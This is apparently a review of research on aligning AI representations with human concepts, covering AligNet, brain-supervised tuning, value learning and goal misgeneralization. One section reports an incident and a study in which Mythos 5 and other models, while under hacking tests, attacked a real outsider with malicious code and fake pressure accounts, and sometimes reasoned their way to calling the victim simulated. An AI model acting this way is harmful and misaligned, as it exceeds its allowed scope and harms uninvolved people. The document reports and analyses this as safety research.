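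Still, the last row suggests that the human data made the difference, because pictures from the same basic category moved apart when the ImageNet classifier learned from the unfitted teacher. The people who judged the THINGS triplets never compared two pictures of the same kind of object, so their judgements can't have directly taught the network that dogs belong together. A likely explanation is that the fit reduced the weight of features people ignore when they compare kinds of object, such as colour and photographic style, and these features also separate one picture of a dog from another.

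Muttenthaler and colleagues checked this explanation with 200 pairs of pictures on which the two versions of the classifier differed most, each pair drawn from a single ImageNet class. Forty-nine participants rated how similar the pictures in each pair were in content. Their ratings correlated at 0.64 with the similarities from the version that had learned from the fitted teacher, and at −0.12 with those from the other version, which could be chance. All 49 gave higher ratings to the pairs that the version trained with the fitted teacher represented as more similar. However, the researchers had told participants to ignore superficial features, which favoured a network that does the same.

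### One-shot learning and unfamiliar pictures

In one-shot learning, a linear probe is trained on a single labelled picture of each class. Muttenthaler and colleagues tested this on ten collections of pictures, including birds, flowers, textures and scenes. Tuning improved accuracy in 32 of 40 combinations of network and collection. In the most striking case, it raised DINOv2's accuracy on breeds of cat and dog to 2.7 times its untuned level.

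Every network also improved on all four BREEDS tasks. But BREEDS is a less strict test here than usual, because its classes and the pictures in the AligNet triplets both come from ImageNet. A probe may learn "dog" from poodles and then be tested on Dalmatians, but the tuned network has already trained on pictures of Dalmatians and on the teacher's estimates of how much they resemble other dogs. The original ImageNet classifiers had also trained on Dalmatians, but with labels that taught them to separate Dalmatians from poodles. The gain therefore shows that tuning usefully reorganized the network's representations of familiar kinds, but it is weaker evidence about kinds the network has never seen.

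ImageNet-A, with its misleading photographs, is a better test of unfamiliar input. All the networks in the main experiment improved on it, by up to 9.5 points. In the supplement, the average gain was 5.6 points on ImageNet-A but only 1.4 on the drawings and sculptures of ImageNet-R and 1.8 on noisy and blurred photographs. The SigLIP networks became slightly worse on the last two. Muttenthaler and colleagues think clearer concepts help with misleading photographs but not when the difficulty comes from the style or quality of the picture.

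They also describe the gains in robustness as comparable to those from state-of-the-art methods designed for the purpose. That is true mainly in comparison with adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist tiny, deliberately misleading changes to pictures. On ImageNet-A, a network with adversarial training scored 8.8%, an ordinary classifier 11.3%, and the tuned classifier 15.2%. A network trained on captions, as CLIP is, reached 50%. The scores for the other methods come from a separate survey, so even the comparison between 11.3% and 15.2% is approximate.

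Networks that start out stronger tend to gain less. CLIP generally gained more than SigLIP, and SigLIP gained more than its successor, SigLIP2. SigLIP2 still improved in most of the one-shot and BREEDS tests, but tuning made almost no difference or worsened its performance on ImageNet-A and the other variants of ImageNet. Perhaps better training on pictures and captions already provides most of what AligNet adds. SigLIP2 may also have had little left to learn from a teacher of the previous generation, and Muttenthaler and colleagues suggest using the largest SigLIP2 as the teacher instead.

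### The same training without the human data

A tuned student differs from the original in at least three ways. It has had more training, it has learned from a large network trained on an enormous number of captioned pictures, and it has partly learned people's similarity judgements. A student tuned on triplets from the unfitted teacher has the first two differences but not the third. Muttenthaler and colleagues call these triplets UnAligNet.

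In one-shot learning, the two teachers' students differed much less from each other than from the original networks. The researchers conclude that the gains come in large part from the teacher and the distillation method. The human data added a small improvement, but it was consistent enough across networks and collections to be statistically significant (p < 0.01). The small size makes sense for tasks such as telling bird species apart, because choices between a dog, a candelabra and a knife contain little information about birds. The captions SigLIP was trained on probably contain much more.

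Depending on the teacher, the ImageNet classifier either moved pictures of the same basic category closer together or pushed them farther apart, and people clearly preferred the first arrangement. But removing the human data did not remove most of the gain in one-shot learning, so that arrangement was probably not the main source of the gain.

Muttenthaler and colleagues also trained a student from random weights on only the AligNet triplets. It agreed with people on THINGS almost as well as the other tuned students did. It also matched those students on the two BREEDS tasks with the broadest classes, and came fairly close on the other two. But with one example per class, it classified only about 27% of ImageNet pictures correctly, compared with 56% for a SigLIP network of the same size, and it did poorly on ImageNet-A and the other variants. This is direct evidence against Sucholutsky and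 Griffiths's suggestion that agreement with people is often sufficient for good generalization, at least when agreement means odd-one-out choices between kinds of object.

For BREEDS and ImageNet-A, the question remains open, because Muttenthaler and colleagues report no results there for students of the unfitted teacher. Their evidence is indirect. When they tuned the large SigLIP network on labels it had produced as the fitted teacher, its BREEDS scores rose too, and some smaller students overtook it on one task. Since a network can't gain new knowledge of the world from its own labels, the researchers take this as a sign that the human part matters more on BREEDS. That is plausible, because grouping different breeds together helps on BREEDS, and the human data encouraged such grouping. But the tuning also gave the network ten million triplets, each with two related pictures and an unrelated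 one, and training on these might help whether the fitted or the unfitted teacher supplies the probabilities. Tuning the same network on labels it produced before fitting would settle the question.

### Choosing the triplets and tuning on people's choices directly

When Muttenthaler and colleagues built each triplet from three random ImageNet pictures, the tuned student networks were consistently and substantially worse at one-shot learning than when the triplets came from clusters. Drawing two pictures from one ImageNet class and the third from another worked as well as using clusters. The clusters came from a space fitted to human judgements, while the ImageNet classes are mostly subordinate, so the benefit doesn't seem to depend on matching the human level of generality. It seems to matter more that two of the pictures belong together in some reasonable way.

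The researchers also tried leaving out the teacher and tuning DINOv1 and a SigLIP network directly on the THINGS choices. Across many training settings, almost all of the tuned networks had lower one-shot accuracy on ImageNet than the original network. More surprisingly, they agreed with people on held-out THINGS triplets less than the AligNet students did, apparently because they had fitted the 1,854 pictures too closely to learn anything general from them.

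Making a network more human-like on one dataset can therefore reduce its accuracy elsewhere. This doesn't show that human judgements are harmful. Direct tuning used random triplets and yes-or-no choices, while AligNet used clusters and probabilities, and either difference could explain part of the result.

gLocal, an earlier method that several of the same researchers introduced in 2023, faced the same danger. It leaves the network's weights alone and changes its representations with a linear map fitted to THINGS. The researchers reported that a map fitted only to human judgements agreed slightly better with people but did worse on other tasks. The gLocal map is also fitted to keep each picture's nearest neighbours the same, which requires an extra set of pictures. The resulting representations follow human judgements in their broad arrangement while keeping the original network's detail.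 When the researchers combined gLocal with Tip-Adapter, a method for adapting caption-trained networks to new tasks, accuracy on the small photographs of CIFAR-100 rose by between 6% and 19% compared with Tip-Adapter alone.

These gains show that changing the similarities between pictures can matter even when it adds no information about them. With thousands of labelled examples, a linear probe could largely undo a linear map. But with one example per class, the probe has to use distances to extend each label to new pictures, so a map that moves a poodle closer to a Dalmatian directly affects which pictures it labels "dog". Human-like similarities should therefore help most when labels are few and follow broad human categories.

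### Tuning networks on brain recordings

The largest reported gains come from tests of this kind. Chen, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision*, used brain scans in place of odd-one-out choices. Three people had viewed each of 1,200 pictures, drawn from 150 ImageNet categories, five times while a scanner recorded activity in their higher visual cortex. The researchers trained one network on the pictures and another on the recordings. In each round, they matched pictures with recordings, then adjusted both networks so that a picture's neighbours lay at the same distances from one another as the neighbours of its recording. They compared these distances using the Gromov-Wasserstein method, which Takahashi and colleagues had used to match networks with people.

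Most of the tests used 50 other ImageNet categories. Chen and colleagues grouped these into eight broader ones, such as "bird" and "clothing", and then into three very broad ones. They used a silhouette score to measure how well each grouping fits CLIP's similarities. The score is near 0 when groups overlap and 1 when they are tight and far apart. Before training, CLIP scored 0.23 for the 50 narrow categories. After training, its score rose from 0.14 to 0.24 for the eight broader categories and from 0.04 to 0.13 for the three broadest. Agreement with people on THINGS rose from 43.7% to 49.9%, well below AligNet's.

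The training also made broad categories easier to learn from few examples. Given one picture of a living thing and one of a lifeless thing, CLIP sorted new pictures about 20 percentage points more accurately than before. In another set of 31 tasks, a network might learn that a duck is an animal and an aeroplane is not, and then have to classify something unlike either, such as bowling. Accuracy on these tasks rose by 11.5 points for CLIP, 13.6 for SimCLR and 9.1 for DINOv2. Using a larger DINOv2 network instead, with about 14 times as many parameters, improved one-shot learning of narrow categories by 11 points but slightly worsened it for the eight broad ones.

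These gains are impressive, but they are hard to credit to the brain data alone. Training used more than 200,000 pictures from the 150 categories and treated a picture and a recording as a match if they came from the same category. The networks therefore also learned which pictures share a category, and SimCLR and DINOv2 had never been trained with such labels before. The main comparisons are with the untuned networks, so they include the effect of the labels. Researchers could separate this effect from that of the brain data by giving each category the recordings from another category, chosen at random. This would keep the information about which pictures share a category but remove the information about how the brain arranges the categories.

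The brain data may well have contributed, because the recordings fell into two clear groups, living and non-living, and the test categories divide the same way. If so, human-like structure helped with learning human categories. The tests didn't include misleading photographs or sketches, so they don't show whether the structure helps with those.

Other studies have used recordings from animals. *Monkey upload* tunes a vision network towards macaque visual cortex. According to that paper, earlier researchers trained networks to match activity in V1 and mostly reported better accuracy and more resistance to adversarial examples and common image corruptions. V1 is an early visual area, so any such benefit probably has little to do with categories such as "dog".

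### Teaching a chatbot people's reasons

Vision networks output numbers, but a multimodal language model can also explain in words why it chose a picture. In *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition*, E, Du and colleagues (2026) used this ability to train three sizes of the open model Qwen3-VL on odd-one-out choices paired with reasons.

The reasons come from an earlier analysis of the THINGS choices, which described each object by 66 interpretable dimensions, such as how metallic it is. For each triplet, E and colleagues removed one dimension at a time and recalculated the probability of the human choice. They treated the dimension that changed this probability most when removed as the reason for the choice, and had a language model write an explanation based on it. The model being trained then learned to produce the explanation followed by the answer. To keep it from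 forgetting other skills, they mixed 80,000 of these examples with 228,000 ordinary ones, such as picture captions and questions about images.

The trained models agreed with people on 56–57% of held-out triplets. E and colleagues then compared them with the original models on MMMU, which contains university-level questions about images, and MMBench, a broader test of visual skills:

| Model size | MMMU before | MMMU after | MMBench before | MMBench after |
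|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 48.4% | 51.6% | 83.0% | 81.4% |
| 8 billion | 50.7% | 54.2% | 83.9% | 83.9% |
| 30 billion | 53.2% | 57.6% | 87.4% | 83.9% |

E and colleagues call the loss on MMBench slight. That is fair for the two smaller models but not for the largest, which lost 3.6 points. The gains on MMMU could come from the ordinary examples, which make up nearly three quarters of the training data, or from practice at reasoning before answering. Training a model on the ordinary examples alone would show how much the human choices add.

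The explanations also may not be people's actual reasons. Nobody asked the participants why they made their choices, and the 66 dimensions are a statistical summary of millions of choices. The method also doesn't account for whether removing a dimension made the human choice more or less likely, so it can pick a dimension that counted against the choice and train the model to give it as the reason.

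## Whether sharing human concepts makes a system act as intended

A system that acts, such as a delivery robot or a chatbot that can run other programs, could label every picture in BREEDS and ImageNet-A correctly and still do something its designers didn't want. The hope that human-like concepts would prevent this depends on three claims:

- The system has the concept that people have in mind, such as "dog" or "harm".
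- Training ties the system's goal to that concept, and not to something that merely accompanied it in the training data.
- The system applies the concept in new situations, even when that makes its task harder.

The delivery robot that trained only with Dalmatians and poodles will probably stop for a beagle if "dog" is already a distinct unit in its representations, because "stop for dogs" is then an easy rule to learn. But if every dog in training was on a lead, "stop for leads" is just as easy to learn. The robot could then recognize a stray as a dog and still run into it.

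### Concepts before values

Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) argue in *Concept Alignment* that people and AI systems need to share the concepts they use to understand the world before anyone can give the systems human values. In *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) give an example of what can go wrong otherwise. Alice wants coffee and prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. She can reach the bakery only through an unlocked building, but she believes the building is locked, so she goes to the restaurant. An observer who assumes she knows the building is unlocked will conclude that she prefers fast food.

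Inverse reinforcement learning, a standard method for inferring what people want from what they do, makes this assumption. Rane and colleagues instead infer two things together, the person's preferences R and the person's picture of the surroundings T:

P(R, T | route) ∝ P(route | R, T) × P(R, T)

Suppose the observer gives even odds on which place Alice prefers and, independently, on whether she knows about the building. She would go to the restaurant in three of the four combinations, and in one of those three she prefers the bakery. So after seeing her go to the restaurant, the observer gives a probability of one third that she prefers the bakery. The standard observer, who is certain that she knows the way, gives this a probability of zero.

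In simulations with three mazes, walkers who didn't know about the shortcuts could reach their preferred goal in only one. The standard method confidently inferred the wrong preference, while the joint method inferred the right one. When the walkers knew about the shortcuts, the two methods did about equally well. A hundred people who watched the same routes also took account of what the walker seemed to know.

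This is good evidence that a system can misjudge what people want if it misunderstands how they see a situation. It doesn't show that a system with the right understanding would do what people want, because the simulated observer's only goal was to infer preferences.

In *Alignment By Default*, John Wentworth, who proposed the natural abstraction hypothesis, gives a 70% chance that networks trained to predict the world will end up with a simple representation of human values, much as they have one of trees. If they do, he gives only a 10–20% chance that a second round of training, on feedback about what people want, will produce a system that scores well by using that representation. That makes the chance of both about 10%.

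The second figure is low because feedback is never a perfect guide to what people want. If the people who rate the delivery robot sometimes mistake a toy for a dog, the rule "stop for whatever a rater would take for a dog" earns more reward than "stop for dogs". Wentworth's hopeful case requires feedback that is good enough to lead the system to the concept but too noisy for the system to learn the raters' mistakes. He concedes that such feedback may not exist. So even Wentworth doubts that the system will adopt the concept as its goal much more than he doubts that the concept exists.

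### Learning ten human values

In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) tested whether judging similarity as people do helps a system learn what people value. They described 50 actions, such as stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper or refusing to pay a taxi driver after a ride. For each of ten values, including morality, honesty and fairness, 20 people rated every action from 0 to 100. Another 200 people rated how similar the actions were.

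An agent then played a game of 1,000 rounds. In each round it chose one of ten actions and received a score close to people's average rating. It practised on 25 of the actions, and then had to choose among the other 25 without learning anything further. To predict the score of an untried action, it used the scores of similar ones. With two known actions and one new one, the prediction in a simplified case is

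predicted score = c × (y₁ + y₂) / (1 + k)

where y₁ and y₂ are the known scores, c is the new action's similarity to each known action, and k is the similarity between the known actions. On a scale from −3 to 3, suppose two thefts score −2 and −1, with c = 0.6 and k = 0.2. The agent predicts −1.5 for a third theft. If it sees only half as much similarity between the new theft and the old ones, it predicts −0.75, and if it sees none, it predicts 0 and has no reason to avoid the new theft. Raising k by 0.3 instead changes the prediction only to −1.2, so agreeing with people about how new actions resemble old ones should matter most. The human data fitted this prediction.

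Wynn and colleagues varied representational alignment in three ways. In a simulation, they scrambled some of the similarities. In the experiments with human ratings, they used similarities from 20 language models, which correlated with people's similarities at between 0.06 and 0.40. They also mixed human similarities into each model's in increasing proportions, which improved the agent's performance. For six of the values, the table gives the correlations between representational alignment and performance across the 20 models. A bad action is one that people rated below 50.

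| Value | Score in practice | Bad actions in practice | Score on new actions | Bad actions among new ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morality | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.63 | −0.69 |
| Integrity | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.61 | −0.51 |
| Honesty | 0.08 | −0.12 | 0.41 | −0.29 |
| Fairness | 0.15 | −0.18 | 0.35 | −0.34 |
| Enjoyability | 0.31 | −0.15 | 0.23 | −0.22 |
| Difficulty | 0.13 | −0.17 | −0.24 | 0.22 |

Agents with more human-like similarities made better choices among new actions for nine of the ten values. The exception was difficulty, perhaps because people differ so much in what they find hard. The evidence for safer learning is weaker. For four values, including morality, these agents took more bad actions during practice. But Wynn and colleagues found that the extra bad actions scored just below 50 and that the agents took far fewer of the worst ones, which counts as safer.

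Some of the benefit may arise because human similarity ratings of actions like these already contain a good deal of moral judgement. Someone comparing stealing a quarter with cheating a taxi driver will probably notice that both are wrong. We therefore can't assume that human-like similarities between dogs and trucks would help in the same way. The effect also nearly vanished when nine large language models played the game in words. They almost never chose a bad action, and the correlation between their representational alignment and their scores was only 0.10. Wynn and colleagues attribute this to the models' extensive training on human preferences.

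The agent's only aim was to earn high ratings from people, so the experiment can't show whether a system with human-like similarities would adopt people's approval as its goal. It does show that these similarities help a system discover what people approve of.

### How training on one value affects others

Developers train chatbots to follow many values at once, and training on one value can have unexpected effects on the others. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) cite a case where training models to be more empathetic made them more likely to promote conspiracy theories. They tried to predict such effects from how a model represents each value.

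They took 66 values from the constitution that Anthropic uses to train its Claude models, and trained four open language models on 49 of them, one value at a time. They then gave the trained models dilemmas in which two values support different actions. They scored an increase in how often a model chose the action supported by a value as a share of the largest possible increase, and a decrease as a share of the largest possible decrease. If a model chose the honest action in 60% of dilemmas before it was trained on fairness and in 80% afterwards, the effect on honesty is (0.8 − 0.6) / (1 − 0.6) = 0.5. If honest choices fell to 45%, the effect is (0.45 − 0.6) / 0.6 = −0.25.

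A value can be represented as the difference between a model's average internal activity on responses that support the value and its average on responses that oppose it. Liu and colleagues compared such representations by cosine similarity and checked whether training on one value had more effect on values with similar representations. Similarities from the best methods based on internal activity had a rank correlation of 0.45 with the actual effects, compared with only 0.05 for similarities between written descriptions of the values. The highest possible correlation was about 0.89, because cosine similarity is the same in both directions, while training on honesty can affect loyalty more than training on loyalty affects honesty.

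The representations also predicted how firmly a model keeps to its values. Liu and colleagues trained one model on 64 different sets of six values, then inserted a reply that violated those values into the conversation and checked whether the model kept violating them. Models whose six values had similar representations tended to resist this better (a correlation of 0.43). Similarity between the descriptions of the values did not significantly predict resistance.

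These results support the idea that the structure of a model's representations affects how its training generalizes, though a correlation of 0.45 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in ranks. They provide little evidence about whether that structure is human-like, because nobody asked people which values belong together. The failure of the descriptions suggests caution, because two values can sound alike to a reader while training on one hardly affects the other. The four models arranged the values in much the same way, with an average correlation of 0.84 across models and training methods, but people might arrange them differently.

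### Capable agents with the wrong goal

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents that kept their skills in new situations but used them for the wrong purpose. Their best-known example is CoinRun, a video game in which an agent has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so getting the coin and running to the right earned the same rewards. The agent learned to run to the right, and when the researchers moved the coin, it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

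Agents sometimes hit the coin by accident, so *CoinRun* (2023) compares a standard agent with a baseline. The standard agent got the coin in 59.1% of levels and the baseline in 55.5%. Even that small lead could come from the standard agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

This experiment doesn't establish that the agent has the concept "coin", so it isn't clearly a case of an agent ignoring a concept it has. Langosco and colleagues examined the part of the agent that estimates future reward, and its estimates hardly changed when a coin was visible. The agent could win every training level without treating the coin as anything in particular, so it may never have learned to.

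Another of their games is better evidence. An agent collected keys to open chests, and it earned a reward only for opening chests. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, where it made sense to pick up every key. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. The agent could presumably tell keys from chests, but it pursued keys even when they no longer helped it open chests.

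In a third game, human-like representations might have helped. An agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. Langosco and colleagues then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, and it went to the gem 89% of the time. Both objects fit its training equally well, so it chose based on its preference for colour over shape. People mostly go by shape when they name objects, and an agent with the same preference might have chosen the line.

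More varied training also helps. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of CoinRun's training levels, the agent was much more likely to pursue it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level learned to find them anywhere. These agents improved because the data separated the coin from the end of the level, without anyone first making their representations more human-like. Human-like representations might reduce the number of such examples an agent needs, as they do in one-shot learning, but these experiments didn't test that.

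### A model that called an attack harmful and carried it out

Today's chatbots can explain what harm is and why attacking a bystander is wrong, so there is less doubt that they have these concepts. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's model Mythos 5. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that the model submitted malicious code to a software project unrelated to the test and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The attempt caused no real-world harm.

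To find out why this happened, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026) replayed the incident without an internet connection. They started from a summary of the model's work just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. Then they either let the model continue its task or asked it about the situation. When asked with about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would be harmful and outside the limits of the test. But when it continued its task with all 16, it still attacked in every run.

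An explicit order was more effective. When the summary also included an instruction not to attack, the model attacked in only 3 of 25 runs. The model needed a concept of an attack to follow this instruction, so the concept did affect its behaviour once an instruction referred to it.

Järviniemi and colleagues tested seven models from Anthropic and OpenAI in this way, and six of them frequently attacked in situations where they classified an attack as harmful to real people. In many runs, the model apparently never assessed whether an attack would cause harm while it worked. Depending on the model, only 11–57% of the attacks included explicit reasoning about harm.

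In other runs, Mythos 5 considered whether the maintainer was a real person and often wrongly concluded that the maintainer was simulated. One reason it gave was that the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, though many human programmers also use such files. All the clearly invalid arguments that the researchers found supported this conclusion, which would make the attack acceptable. The researchers call this motivated reasoning and suspect that training to complete tasks causes it, but they lack the training details needed to confirm this. A model can thus have the concept of a real person and fail to apply it when doing so would interfere with the task.

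The gap between models' answers and actions may be somewhat smaller than it looks. Asking a model whether an attack would cause harm draws its attention to harm, which it might not have considered otherwise. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap in three models. Some models also suspected that the replay was a simulation, but the researchers don't think this undermines their main findings about Mythos 5.

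In another 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 1% for Opus 5 and none for Opus 5.5, two other Anthropic models. When Mythos 5 didn't try, its reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, while Opus 5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or not allowed. Opus 5 therefore appears to be guided by the right concept, but Anthropic's newer models also suspected much more often that someone was testing their alignment, so the researchers can't tell how much of the improvement would carry over to real work.

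### When human categories are the wrong ones

A system that reliably followed human concepts could still act badly if those concepts didn't suit the task well. Wynn and colleagues illustrate this with an agent whose reward depended only on the number of characters in an action's description. During practice, the agent averaged 80 points using similarities based on length and 70 using human similarities. But with new actions, it did slightly better using human similarities (48 against 44), which the researchers attribute to the particular actions chosen.

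Protein folding is a more important example. Proteins are chains of amino acids, and two chains with little in common can fold into nearly the same shape. People have no everyday sense of which chains will do this, so a network would gain nothing by copying their judgements of similarity. It has to learn from measured structures instead.

Using human similarity judgments can do harm where people's strong impressions are wrong. Most people would judge photographs of the death cap, a deadly mushroom, to be similar to photographs of some edible mushrooms. A network that extended the label "edible" along those similarities would repeat the mistake that poisons foragers. Social biases could spread in the same way. If the people who supply the ratings see job applicants with the same accent as alike, a system that learns from those ratings may mark down the others when one applicant performs poorly.

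It also matters whose concepts a system shares. Wynn and colleagues used ratings from English-speaking internet users in the United States and averaged them, which hides disagreement. Taxonomists, landscapers and maintenance workers in one city sort the same trees differently, and people probably differ at least as much over what is fair or loyal.

Alice's trip for coffee suggests how a system could use human concepts without being limited by them. The observer has one map of the town as it is and another of the town as Alice sees it. It needs her map to work out that she would rather go to the bakery, and the accurate map to tell her that the building is unlocked.
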